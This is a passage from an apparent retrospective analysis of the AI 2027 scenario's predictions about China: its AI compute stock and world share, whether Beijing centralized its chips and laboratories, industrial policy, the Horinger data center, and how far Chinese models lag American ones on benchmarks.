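| Legally imported | 1 million H20s or similar | 250,000 | 150,000 | Under 20,000 |
| **Total in China** | | **3,000,000** | **3,470,000** | **About 2,600,000** |
| Rented abroad | Not listed | None | None | 1 million or more |

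The estimate of 2.6 million could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand. Depending only on where smuggling through 2025 falls within Epoch AI's range, the total could be anywhere from about 2.2 million to 3.5 million. The scenario's figure of three million is well within those bounds, so it is consistent with the estimate, but the estimate is too uncertain to confirm it.

Grunewald's forecast for 2026 would give a lower total. Grunewald expected China to acquire 800,000 H100e during the year, with a 90% range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. About 60% of this, or 480,000 chips, was to be legally imported H200s. The H200s came late and in much smaller numbers, but Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is more than four times Grunewald's. If Grunewald was right about Huawei, China had only about 2.3 million H100e in mid-2026.

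### The world total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives the best public estimate of the world's stock. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, of which about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes three months to install. Dean's supplement projected 18 million for that date. The 20 million is the better comparison because Dean adds up the chips produced each year, so the projection was about 10% too low.

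Sales then grew faster than the scenario expected. According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5% of the total from the leading chip designers, so together they shipped about 4.5 million. Epoch AI's Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chipmakers would have sold nearly 13 million H100e in the first half of 2026, bringing the running total to about 33 million.

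The compute forecast behind Europe 2031, a later scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that the world's capacity will grow a little more slowly, at about 2.2 times a year. Starting from the same 20 million, that gives 30 million in mid-2026, while Dean's projections imply about 27 million. By the end of 2026, the two growth rates give between 44 million and 53 million, compared with Dean's 40 million.

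### China's share in mid-2026

The 2.6 million H100e inside China were 8% or 9% of a world total of 30 million to 33 million. If Chinese companies were still renting about 1 million H100e, adding these chips raises their share to 11% or 12%. If their rentals had grown as fast as the world's stock since the end of 2025, to about 1.7 million, the share was 13% or 14%. Some growth in rentals seems likely, since Grunewald expected the largest ByteDance and Oracle cluster to reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s, or 625,000 H100e, in the summer of 2026.

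The scenario's claim of 12% therefore partly held. It was about right for the computing power that Chinese organizations used, which is how Dean's supplement defined the share. But *AI 2027* places all 3 million H100e in China, and 12% was too high by about a third for computing power located there.

The trend was also less favorable to China than the scenario implied. In mid-2025 the world had about 12 million H100e, and the 1.4 million inside China made up almost 12% of that. Over the next year China's stock nearly doubled, as predicted, but the world's grew at least 2.5-fold. China would have needed 3.6 to 4 million H100e at home to keep its share.

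Ownership data for both countries show a similar shift. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power has fallen. A Taiwanese news article on a later Epoch AI study, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), reports that the United States acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power from 2022 onward but 78% in the first half of 2026.

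### Why published shares differ so much

Published figures for China's share run from about 5% to about 15%, mostly because they count different chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI put the share at just over 5%. This covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies had bought openly by the end of 2025, and leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Adding the missing categories one at a time accounts for nearly the whole range:

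| Chips counted, end of 2025 | H100e added | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 | 5–6% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 1,760,000 | 9% |
| Chips from smaller Chinese companies | 200,000 | 1,960,000 | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 2,990,000 | 15% |

ChinaTalk's own total comes to 14% because it has a lower figure for smuggling. (ChinaTalk describes this as about an eighth, but 2.8 million is closer to a seventh of 20 million.)

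Shares based on ownership also can't be added to shares based on use. A chip that Oracle owns and ByteDance rents counts toward the American share in Epoch AI's ownership data and toward China's share in ChinaTalk's estimate, so adding China's 14% to an American share of about 75% counts some chips twice.

Estimates of China's share also depend on whether they measure computation or electric power. The compute forecast for Europe 2031 uses Epoch AI's ownership data to give China about 5% of the world's AI computing power in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts. It attributes the difference to Chinese hardware doing less computation per watt. The H20, an American design, probably contributes as well, because it can draw up to 400 watts, more than half as much as an H100, for 15% of the arithmetic speed. The 11.5% is a share of electric power, so it doesn't support the scenario's 12%, which is a share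 of computation.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a large supply of electricity but relatively little computing power. It is one of the largest sites in China, and its AI equipment can draw up to 286 megawatts. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

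Counting chips without accounting for their speed also makes China's share look larger. The October study that 何 describes gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their performance, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The study relies mainly on customs records of exports from Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips. Its 10% matches the running total for all chips inside China, but the export records would not include chips that Huawei packages in China, so the match may be a coincidence.

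Chinese officials and academics sometimes cite higher figures. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%. Wu was referring to general computing capacity, which normally includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so the figure is weak evidence about the scenario's claim.

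### Whether the scenario was right for the right reasons

Two of the scenario's individual numbers were close: its starting stock for mid-2025 and its forecast of smuggling. Together these make up almost two-thirds of the 3 million H100e total.

AI 2027's figure for Chinese-made chips was right only because its errors in chip count and chip power canceled out. If AI 2027 had used the correct rating for the 910C with the same production forecast, its total would have been about 1.1 million H100e too high instead of 400,000. Its forecast for legal imports was almost entirely wrong, and no other source inside China made up the shortfall.

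AI 2027's forecast that China would have a 12% share held up only because of another offsetting error. AI 2027 underestimated how fast the rest of the world would add chips, so China's domestic stock fell short of 12%. Rented chips, which the footnote leaves out, made up the difference.

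## Whether China pooled its chips and laboratories, and what its industrial policy did

In mid-2026, China's computing power was fairly close to the scenario's figure, but *AI 2027* also predicted that Beijing would take charge of it. DeepCent's collective would use almost half of that computing power, and most new chips would go to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear plant.

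The public evidence strongly suggests that China did not pool its chips and laboratories. Beijing made AI a higher priority, but mostly asked companies and local governments to use AI more widely, and it left companies to compete to build it.

| Part of the prediction | Due | Situation in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top leadership commits fully to AI | Mid-2026 | AI runs through the new Five-Year Plan, mainly as something to deploy | Partly held |
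| Companies have to share their research | Mid-2026 | No known requirement | Failed |
| The best researchers merge into one group | Mid-2027 | Companies poach them from each other | Not yet due |
| One collective uses almost 50% of China's compute | Mid-2026 | Many separate owners | Failed |
| One site has power for the world's largest cluster | Mid-2026 | The largest known sites are far smaller than the American leader | Failed |
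| That site gets over 80% of new chips | Mid-2026 | Many companies still buy their own | Failed |

The merger of researchers has until mid-2027 because the scenario has it take about a year.

In a short summary on the scenario's website, all new chips go to the CDZ, which has 10% of the world's AI compute. The full story makes a weaker claim. In it, the CDZ has 2 million H100e in February 2027, or between 4% and 5% of the world total that Dean projected. The full story is the fairer version to test because it gives dates and explains why some chips stay outside the CDZ.

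### What China's leaders committed to

In April 2025, three weeks after the scenario came out, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to develop AI through a "new whole-of-nation system", in which the state mobilizes companies, universities and laboratories behind a national goal. The government's AI Plus plan followed in August. In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

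That is a real change, and it came slightly earlier than in the scenario. But in the scenario the General Secretary acts because Party hawks warn about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Johanna Costigan notes in the same collection that there have been some official signals about AGI, but not many. Xi has also tried to restrain some investment, asking in July 2025 whether every province needed to go into AI, computing power and electric cars.

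Past policy gives another reason to doubt that alarm would lead to nationalization. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that since 2017 Chinese leaders have tended to tighten control over AI when they felt confident in China's technology and economy, and to loosen control and promote AI when they felt behind. If that pattern continues, fear of losing to the United States would lead Beijing to give companies more freedom.

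### Rivalry among the laboratories

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes a market in which more than 5,000 AI companies compete so hard that they destroy each other's profits. ByteDance cut the price of one of its models by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% price cut for its V4-Pro model. Companies also offer millions to hire rivals' researchers.

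The price cuts are only weak evidence against pooling, because companies could share research and still compete for customers. Poaching is stronger evidence, because a company pays a rival's researcher partly for what that person knows, and it would have less reason to if the government already made the rival share its methods.

The number of competitors is also growing. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three large companies from other industries have started building language models from scratch. They appear to be the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the game developer miHoYo. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on its own cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, Meituan's cluster is one of the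 larger training clusters of domestic chips in China.

Some consolidation is happening through investment. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with backing from Tencent. Tencent develops its own models, so the two could end up cooperating more closely. But the deal is commercial, and DeepSeek needs it because the state has not given it anything like DeepCent's resources.

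Chinese companies learn from one another because many of them publish their models' weights and describe their methods. This voluntary sharing achieves part of what the scenario's compulsory sharing was for, but American companies can read the same publications.

### Who has the chips

No public source divides China's computing power by owner. Dean's estimate for the end of 2024 is the best starting point. It attributes about two-thirds of China's total to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and the rest to rented or smuggled chips. That leaves almost nothing for Huawei, the state-owned telecom carriers or local governments, which all have data centers, so Dean probably overstated the internet companies' share.

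Huawei has become more important since then. It had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and it keeps some of its output for its own cloud business. The three state carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, also rent out computing power. Local governments have paid for many smaller centers.

Companies control much of the expansion, as their spending shows. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. The companies bear the risk themselves. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are spending more cash than they take in, and revenue from AI laboratories covers less than 8% of the year's investment.

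Much of the rest is in small installations. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that cloud utilization is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. State-owned companies and government agencies have long preferred to run their own servers. As a result, many scattered data centers compete for the same scarce AI chips.

AI 2027 allowed for some of this by leaving half of China's compute out of the collective. But it wrongly assumed that Beijing could quickly take over the other half, which would have meant requisitioning chips that a few private companies had bought to serve paying customers.

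### Eastern Data, Western Compute

China already had a national program for placing data centers. Most of its internet users live in the east, where land and electricity are expensive. The west and north have space and cheap power, including a lot of wind and solar. In early 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute to move suitable computing work there. Storage, backups and model training can usually run far from users, while services that need a fast response stay near them.

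The program has eight regional hubs. Four are near large populations: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The government designated ten areas within the hubs for data center clusters. Each cluster is a district where many owners build data centers, and the machines do not necessarily work together.

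*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that by 2023 China had 633 large data centers, 60 centers designed for AI and 14 national supercomputing centers. But *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, finds that many sites in western China still mostly handle storage and general computing, while the most advanced facilities are in rich cities. Schaefer says local officials raced to build data centers to meet targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them.

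Lin reports that more than 30 provincial governments back their preferred AI companies. Anhui's development plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. Local officials want credit for the next DeepSeek, and sending their chips to another province would not help them get it.

Beijing plans to reduce the waste by connecting the data centers. The Five-Year Plan calls for a nationwide computing network with a platform that monitors capacity and assigns work. If a center in Gansu has idle chips, the network should be able to send it a job from Shanghai. This form of pooling is the part of the plan that most resembles the scenario, but the owners keep their machines, and the network is meant to serve customers of all kinds.

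Connecting distant machines is much less useful for training one large model. The chips in a training run have to combine their results repeatedly, and a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber, compared with microseconds inside a data center. Developers can reduce the problem by combining results less often, but this makes training somewhat less efficient. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by an infrastructure vendor, describes a test network of 40 cities that began operating in December 2025 and supposedly achieves 98% of a single data center's efficiency. A very large training run spread across several cities would be good evidence for that figure. Until there is one, the network is better evidence of China's interest in distributed computing than of its ability to replace a huge single site.

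### Huawei's data center at Horinger

The best-studied large AI site in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger, which is part of the Inner Mongolia hub and lies near the regional capital, Hohhot. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Cottier and Bye worked this out mainly from satellite images. An AI server turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can use. They identified four buildings with enough cooling for AI and inferred that three were running, partly from water vapor above a cooling tower and from fan blades that had moved while the satellite was taking the picture. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips the buildings contained, assuming four months between sale and use.

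The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100e. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, which is wide because nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Colossus 2 alone has more than two-fifths as much computing power as all of China had in mid-2026.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a database entry on the site, gives its history and likely growth:

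| Date | H100e | Power in use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Horinger is growing quickly, but it receives only a small part of China's new chips, whereas AI 2027 predicted that a single site would receive over 80% of them. Between May and December 2026, Horinger should gain about 63,000 H100e. That is roughly an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei produces in seven months, and a smaller share of all the chips reaching China.

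Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs for other large sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei owns one, in Wuhu, Anhui province, and VNET, which rents out data-center space, owns the other, in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. If each has around 100,000 H100e, the three sites together have about a tenth of the computing power inside China. AI 2027 predicted that the CDZ would have 40% by February 2027.

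More recently, *China Projects 4 Trillion RMB Investment in Computing Power Network by 2030*, a brief summary of an announcement by the state planning agency, the NDRC, described a cluster of 100,000 chips as the first of that size to use only Chinese chips. If the chips are Huawei's current models, the cluster provides between 50,000 and 76,000 H100e. It is probably a little smaller than Horinger and would supply at most 4% of the computing power that the scenario gives the CDZ in February 2027.

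### Why Tianwan was an unlikely place

Tianwan is on the coast of Jiangsu province, north of Shanghai. Its eight reactors will have a total capacity of about 9 gigawatts once the last two are running, so the plant could in principle supply the CDZ's 2 gigawatts. A nuclear plant also provides steady power, and a coastal site is easy to guard.

Of the three largest sites that Cottier and Bye identified, the nearest to Tianwan is in Wuhu, nearly 400 kilometers away. But their search concentrated on the established hubs, so it is weak evidence about Tianwan, which is outside them.

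National policy makes the location look unlikely, because the government wants big data centers near wind and solar power. MLex's *China's five-year energy plan backs AI integration, green power for data centers* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 energy plan that coordinates large renewable bases with the national computing hubs. The 15th Five-Year Plan aims for about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, but its passage on coastal reactors does not mention data centers.

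Tianwan was probably just an illustrative location. If Beijing had built a comparable site in Inner Mongolia, the prediction could fairly be called largely correct. But no Chinese site on that scale is known, and that counts against the forecast much more than a wrong location would.

### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

State Council (2025), the central government's order on the AI Plus initiative, tells ministries and local governments to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for adoption of AI agents and new-generation smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The targets are vague about what counts as adoption. Because the devices include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and home appliances, China could meet the targets largely through ordinary consumer upgrades.

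The order supports research on better model designs and on the technology for very large computing clusters, but it sets no target for how capable Chinese models should be. It also encourages companies to publish models openly and to keep talented employees with shares and stock options. Open publication and employee shares would not make much sense for a secret national project whose researchers all worked for the same organization.

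Ministries have turned the order into plans for particular industries. A plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls for 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 model applications by 2027. China's actual leaders have promoted AI while keeping the preference for manufacturing that the scenario's General Secretary abandons.

The 15th Five-Year Plan makes AI Plus part of a broader program. In Euclera's English translation, it promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other weak points. It also calls for new national computing hubs, cheaper computing power for small companies, and "market-oriented" computing infrastructure. It promises only "feasibility studies" for very large clusters, which suggests that the government had not already chosen a site and begun construction. The plan mentions general AI only as something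 to explore.

Some of the plan's language could support closer cooperation, such as its proposal to organize algorithm research around specific tasks that bring different fields together. But Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points out in the DigiChina collection that the plan would give leading companies more autonomy over technical methods, partners and spending, even on state-funded projects.

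A separate plan for the communications industry sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing power by 2030, up from 2,185, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, the target equals about 10 million H100s. The ministry would then expect to take until around the end of the decade to reach the 8.3 million H100e that the scenario gives China in August 2027, little more than two years after the scenario's publication.

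The ministry's target is probably cautious. According to the NDRC announcement, China's AI computing power was 2.8 times its level a year earlier, but the target requires growth of only about 40% a year. Officials often choose goals they are confident of meeting. Even so, a government that had just made computing power its highest priority would probably have asked for more.

### Money, domestic chips and electricity

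The state gives chipmakers a lot of money through its main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, whose third phase began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan. In January 2025 the Big Fund helped set up a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina collection that some large banks also plan to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30%.

These sums are modest beside corporate spending. The 13 companies in Rhodium's forecast plan to spend almost three times as much in 2026 alone as the third phase of the Big Fund will invest over several years. The Henan government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) gives a figure of 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure by 2030, but that total includes telephone networks and money from companies.

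The leading laboratories are short of money. According to Stan, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "we simply can’t afford to train the largest models". Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Rhodium's Logan Wright expects a lack of financing to hold China back more than chip controls in the long run. Beijing cannot make factories produce chips they do not know how to make, but it could easily give DeepSeek a few billion dollars. That it has not done so suggests that catching up with the best American model is not an overriding national goal.

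USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), a newsletter from a commission that advises the US Congress, observes that Chinese leaders have pressed AI companies harder to use domestic hardware than to train their models in a particular way. Reuters reported in November 2025 that regulators had told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any they had installed. Officials also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and rationed the H200.

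Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to 50% for large data centers that use Chinese chips, according to Sinolytics. The discount makes up for the chips' inefficiency. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, while an Nvidia H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including the rest of its server. At half price, electricity for a Huawei data center costs less than electricity for H100s with the same nominal performance, though probably more than for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

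China can afford such subsidies because it has so much electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. The scenario was right about this advantage. In it, the CDZ has enough electricity at least a year before it has enough chips.

Rules that favor domestic chips partly conflict with the scenario's plan, because Beijing accepted slower progress in the short term so that Chinese chipmakers would have customers. A government that wanted the best model as soon as possible would instead buy every Nvidia chip it could and send them all to its main laboratory.

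### Limits on researchers and foreign investors

In the scenario, leading researchers move into secure housing at the CDZ. The real restrictions are milder. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets or be detained by American officials. According to other press reports that spring, DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

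Foreign ownership of AI companies with Chinese founders has also become harder. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that its Chinese founders started and later moved to Singapore. China's Commerce Ministry began a review the next month. Peng reports that by October 2026 Manus had separated from Meta and raised $500 million from investors.

These measures show that Beijing regards AI researchers and companies as strategic assets. They keep knowledge in China without requiring anyone to work for the state or share results with a rival, so they fit the scenario's emphasis on security but not its merger of the laboratories.

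### Spreading AI and racing to build it

A country can try to gain from AI in two ways that require different uses of the same chips. It can try to build the most capable system possible, which favors putting many chips in one place, with fast connections between them, and giving them to the best research team. Or it can try to get existing systems into as many factories, hospitals and offices as possible. Those users need cheap models and reliable service, and the chips that run the models can be spread across hundreds of places.

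The German Marshall Fund's analysis of the Five-Year Plan, *China's Next Technology Push*, concludes that Beijing is treating AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizing practical uses. Electricity is the usual comparison. The countries that gained most from it were those that rebuilt their factories around it, which were not always those that invented the best generator.

AI 2027 would answer that AI, unlike electricity, can speed up its own improvement, so a small lead could grow until wide adoption of older models hardly matters. On that view, a government that understood the situation would start to concentrate its chips. China's policy makes more sense if its leaders expect AI to improve steadily, or think they can copy any breakthrough within months.

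The distinction isn't absolute, because AI Plus creates customers for Chinese laboratories, whose revenue can pay for training, and chips that serve users during the day can run experiments at night. Chorzempa also sees similarities with the American government's AI plan, which treats AI as a strategic contest and promotes its wide use. But the more successful AI Plus is, the more of China's limited computing power goes to serving users, leaving less for a national training project.

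### Whether centralization is partial or hidden

Beijing has many of the tools it would need to pool computing power, even though Chinese companies compete with one another. The NDRC has to approve each purchase of H200s, and officials have told companies what they may use the chips for. State-funded data centers have to buy Chinese chips. The planned computing network would let the government see how much capacity exists and give it a technical means of assigning work. As Lin acknowledges, Chinese law also allows Beijing to compel companies to cooperate.

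Companies are also coordinating more closely. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to a new SenseTime model on the day it was released in November. This helps Chinese companies replace Nvidia. But chipmakers routinely do this kind of work with software developers, and the chipmakers in the article are competing to run the same model.

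Some observers think the important state project may be a little-noticed one in Wuhan. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes the program, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone have run since 2021. It explores a different route to general AI, in which agents learn by interacting with the physical world, and its backers plan to extend it nationwide. The program shows that the state supports AGI research, but not that DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others have handed over chips or researchers.

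Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism", which fits the evidence better than "nationalization". The government influences which chips companies buy, where they build and whom they sell to, but several companies still compete to build the best model.

A secret project is harder to rule out. A government building the CDZ would have good reasons to hide it, and outsiders do not know where most AI chips are. The database in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The scenario's team expected to have heard of any consolidation, but that is not strong evidence against a secret one.

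The scenario's version would be hard to hide because of its size. If one site received 80% of the AI chips that China makes in the second half of 2026, it would gain about 440,000 H100e by the end of the year. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would use more than 900 megawatts, over five times what Horinger uses now. The cooling equipment and power lines would be visible from space, but analysts would have to look in the right place.

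The missing chips would also have been noticeable at Chinese cloud companies, which could not have expanded in late 2026 with only a fifth of the new supply. Listed companies would have had to explain this to investors. Instead, Alibaba and Tencent warned in November that new American restrictions would slow their growth in AI. A smaller secret laboratory is quite possible. One with 50,000 H100e would need only 2% of China's computing power, and outsiders might not notice it. It would not match the project in AI 2027, which brings together most of the country's talent and new chips.

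Beijing may still decide to pool its resources, but construction would limit how quickly it could follow the scenario. Huawei cleared the land at Horinger in October 2023 and opened its first AI building there 20 months later. At that pace, a site begun in December 2026 would open in August 2028. The government could move faster by taking over existing data centers, but the three largest together have perhaps 300,000 H100e, and the scenario requires 2 million in the CDZ by February 2027. Beijing could order laboratories to share their research at any time, because that requires no new buildings.

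## How far Chinese models lag behind American ones

*AI 2027* made two predictions about model quality whose dates have now passed. It predicted that by early 2026 an open-weight model would match Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model of late 2025. It also put DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026.

In mid-2026, publicly available Chinese models lagged American ones by about four to six and a half months, depending on the tests. This is consistent with the six-month lag that AI 2027 predicted for DeepCent. But AI 2027 compared DeepCent with OpenBrain's best models, including any it had not released, and outsiders cannot directly measure the gap with unreleased models.

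### Turning test scores into months

Researchers measure the lag by giving American and Chinese models the same tests and combining each model's results into one score. They then find the first American model that scored at least as high as a given Chinese model. The lag is the time between the two releases.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such score. Epoch AI calculates it from many benchmarks of differing difficulty, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same ones. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, has 130 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.

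Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B Thinking, for example, came out on 25 July 2025 and scores 145.3. The first American model above that level was OpenAI's o3, which scores 146.8 and came out on 16 April 2025, so the lag is 100 days.

This figure is approximate. The lag is 217 days if counted from 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. The Qwen3 score also has an error range of 141.9 to 148.4. At the top of that range, Qwen3 would have been ahead of both o3 and Grok 4, which xAI had released two weeks earlier.

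Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its data list o3 under both its announcement date and its release date, which may be why the minimum is longer than the 100-day gap.

### From DeepSeek R1 to the end of 2025

DeepSeek R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and how far it lagged depends on which OpenAI model it matched. State of AI compares R1's published scores with the full version of o1's, released the month before. R1 scored slightly higher on two sets of mathematics problems (79.8% to 79.2%, and 97.3% to 96.4%) and on a test of fixing software bugs (49.2% to 48.9%). Those results suggest a lag of about six weeks.

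*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's lag at 130 days, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The o1 preview came out 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024. This supports the view in *AI 2027* that the true gap was wider than a month.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is less favorable to the Chinese models. On its tests, neither R1 nor an improved version from May 2025 matched o1. Eleven months after the o1 preview came out, newer models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai roughly matched DeepSeek's but still trailed o1.

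The table lists the main Chinese releases of 2025 that Epoch AI has scored. The lag for R1 is Raschka's estimate, and the others come from comparing Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Release | Model | ECI | First American match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 139.3 | o1 preview | 130 days |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.3 | o3 | 100 days |
| 24 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | o3 | 161 days |
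| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | o3 | 204 days |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 144.6 | o3 and o4-mini | 229 days |

Chinese models caught up with o3 in July, but their scores then stopped rising. Over the next four months, three Chinese companies released leading models that all scored about 145. American models reached 150 with GPT-5 in August and 154 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November.

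The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department, reported something similar. It found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which came out in August.

### The open-weight model of early 2026

AI 2027 does not say that the open-weight model matching Agent-0 is Chinese, but by early 2026 the leading open-weight models were.

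Agent-0 has no exact real counterpart. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains it with 10^27 operations, while Epoch AI roughly estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. A fairer test is whether an open-weight model had matched the best public models of late 2025, regardless of how much computing power those models had used.

M2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, nearly matched the American model Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test made up of real software bugs. The website Brain Drip reports that M2.5 scored 80.2% in February 2026, while Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, scored 80.9%.

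Open-weight models lag a little more on broader measures. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A February release with that lag would match the best closed models of October 2025, when OpenAI's best were GPT-5 and its more expensive Pro version. On CAISI's tests, no Chinese model reached GPT-5's level until DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 April, and none reached the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, until June.

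The prediction was partly right. Open-weight models matched recent frontier American models in the first half of 2026, but on the stricter tests this happened a few months later than predicted. It was also a fairly safe prediction, since R1 had come close to doing the same a year earlier.

### The releases of 2026

Several groups have measured the lag of the main 2026 models, with very different results:

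| Release | Model | Artificial Analysis indexes | CAISI, all subjects | Cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | 8 months | 4–7 months |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 6 months | 4–7 months |
| 27 July | Kimi K3 | 3.1 months | None published | Far behind, not given in months |
| August | GLM-5.3 | None published | None published | 6–7 months |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months | None published | None published |

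The figures for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in the Artificial Analysis column come from yaroslavvb's chart *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches each record-setting open model with the first closed model to reach the same score. The figures for the two Kimi models come from Raschka. According to Tunguz (2026), Alibaba previewed a large new model, Qwen 3.8, on 19 July, three days after Moonshot announced K3.

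Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag in Raschka's list of major releases. It scores 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

A single model's lag depends a lot on which dates are used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. The lag up to that date was only 52 days. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, it had grown to 93 days, the "about three months" that Raschka reports.

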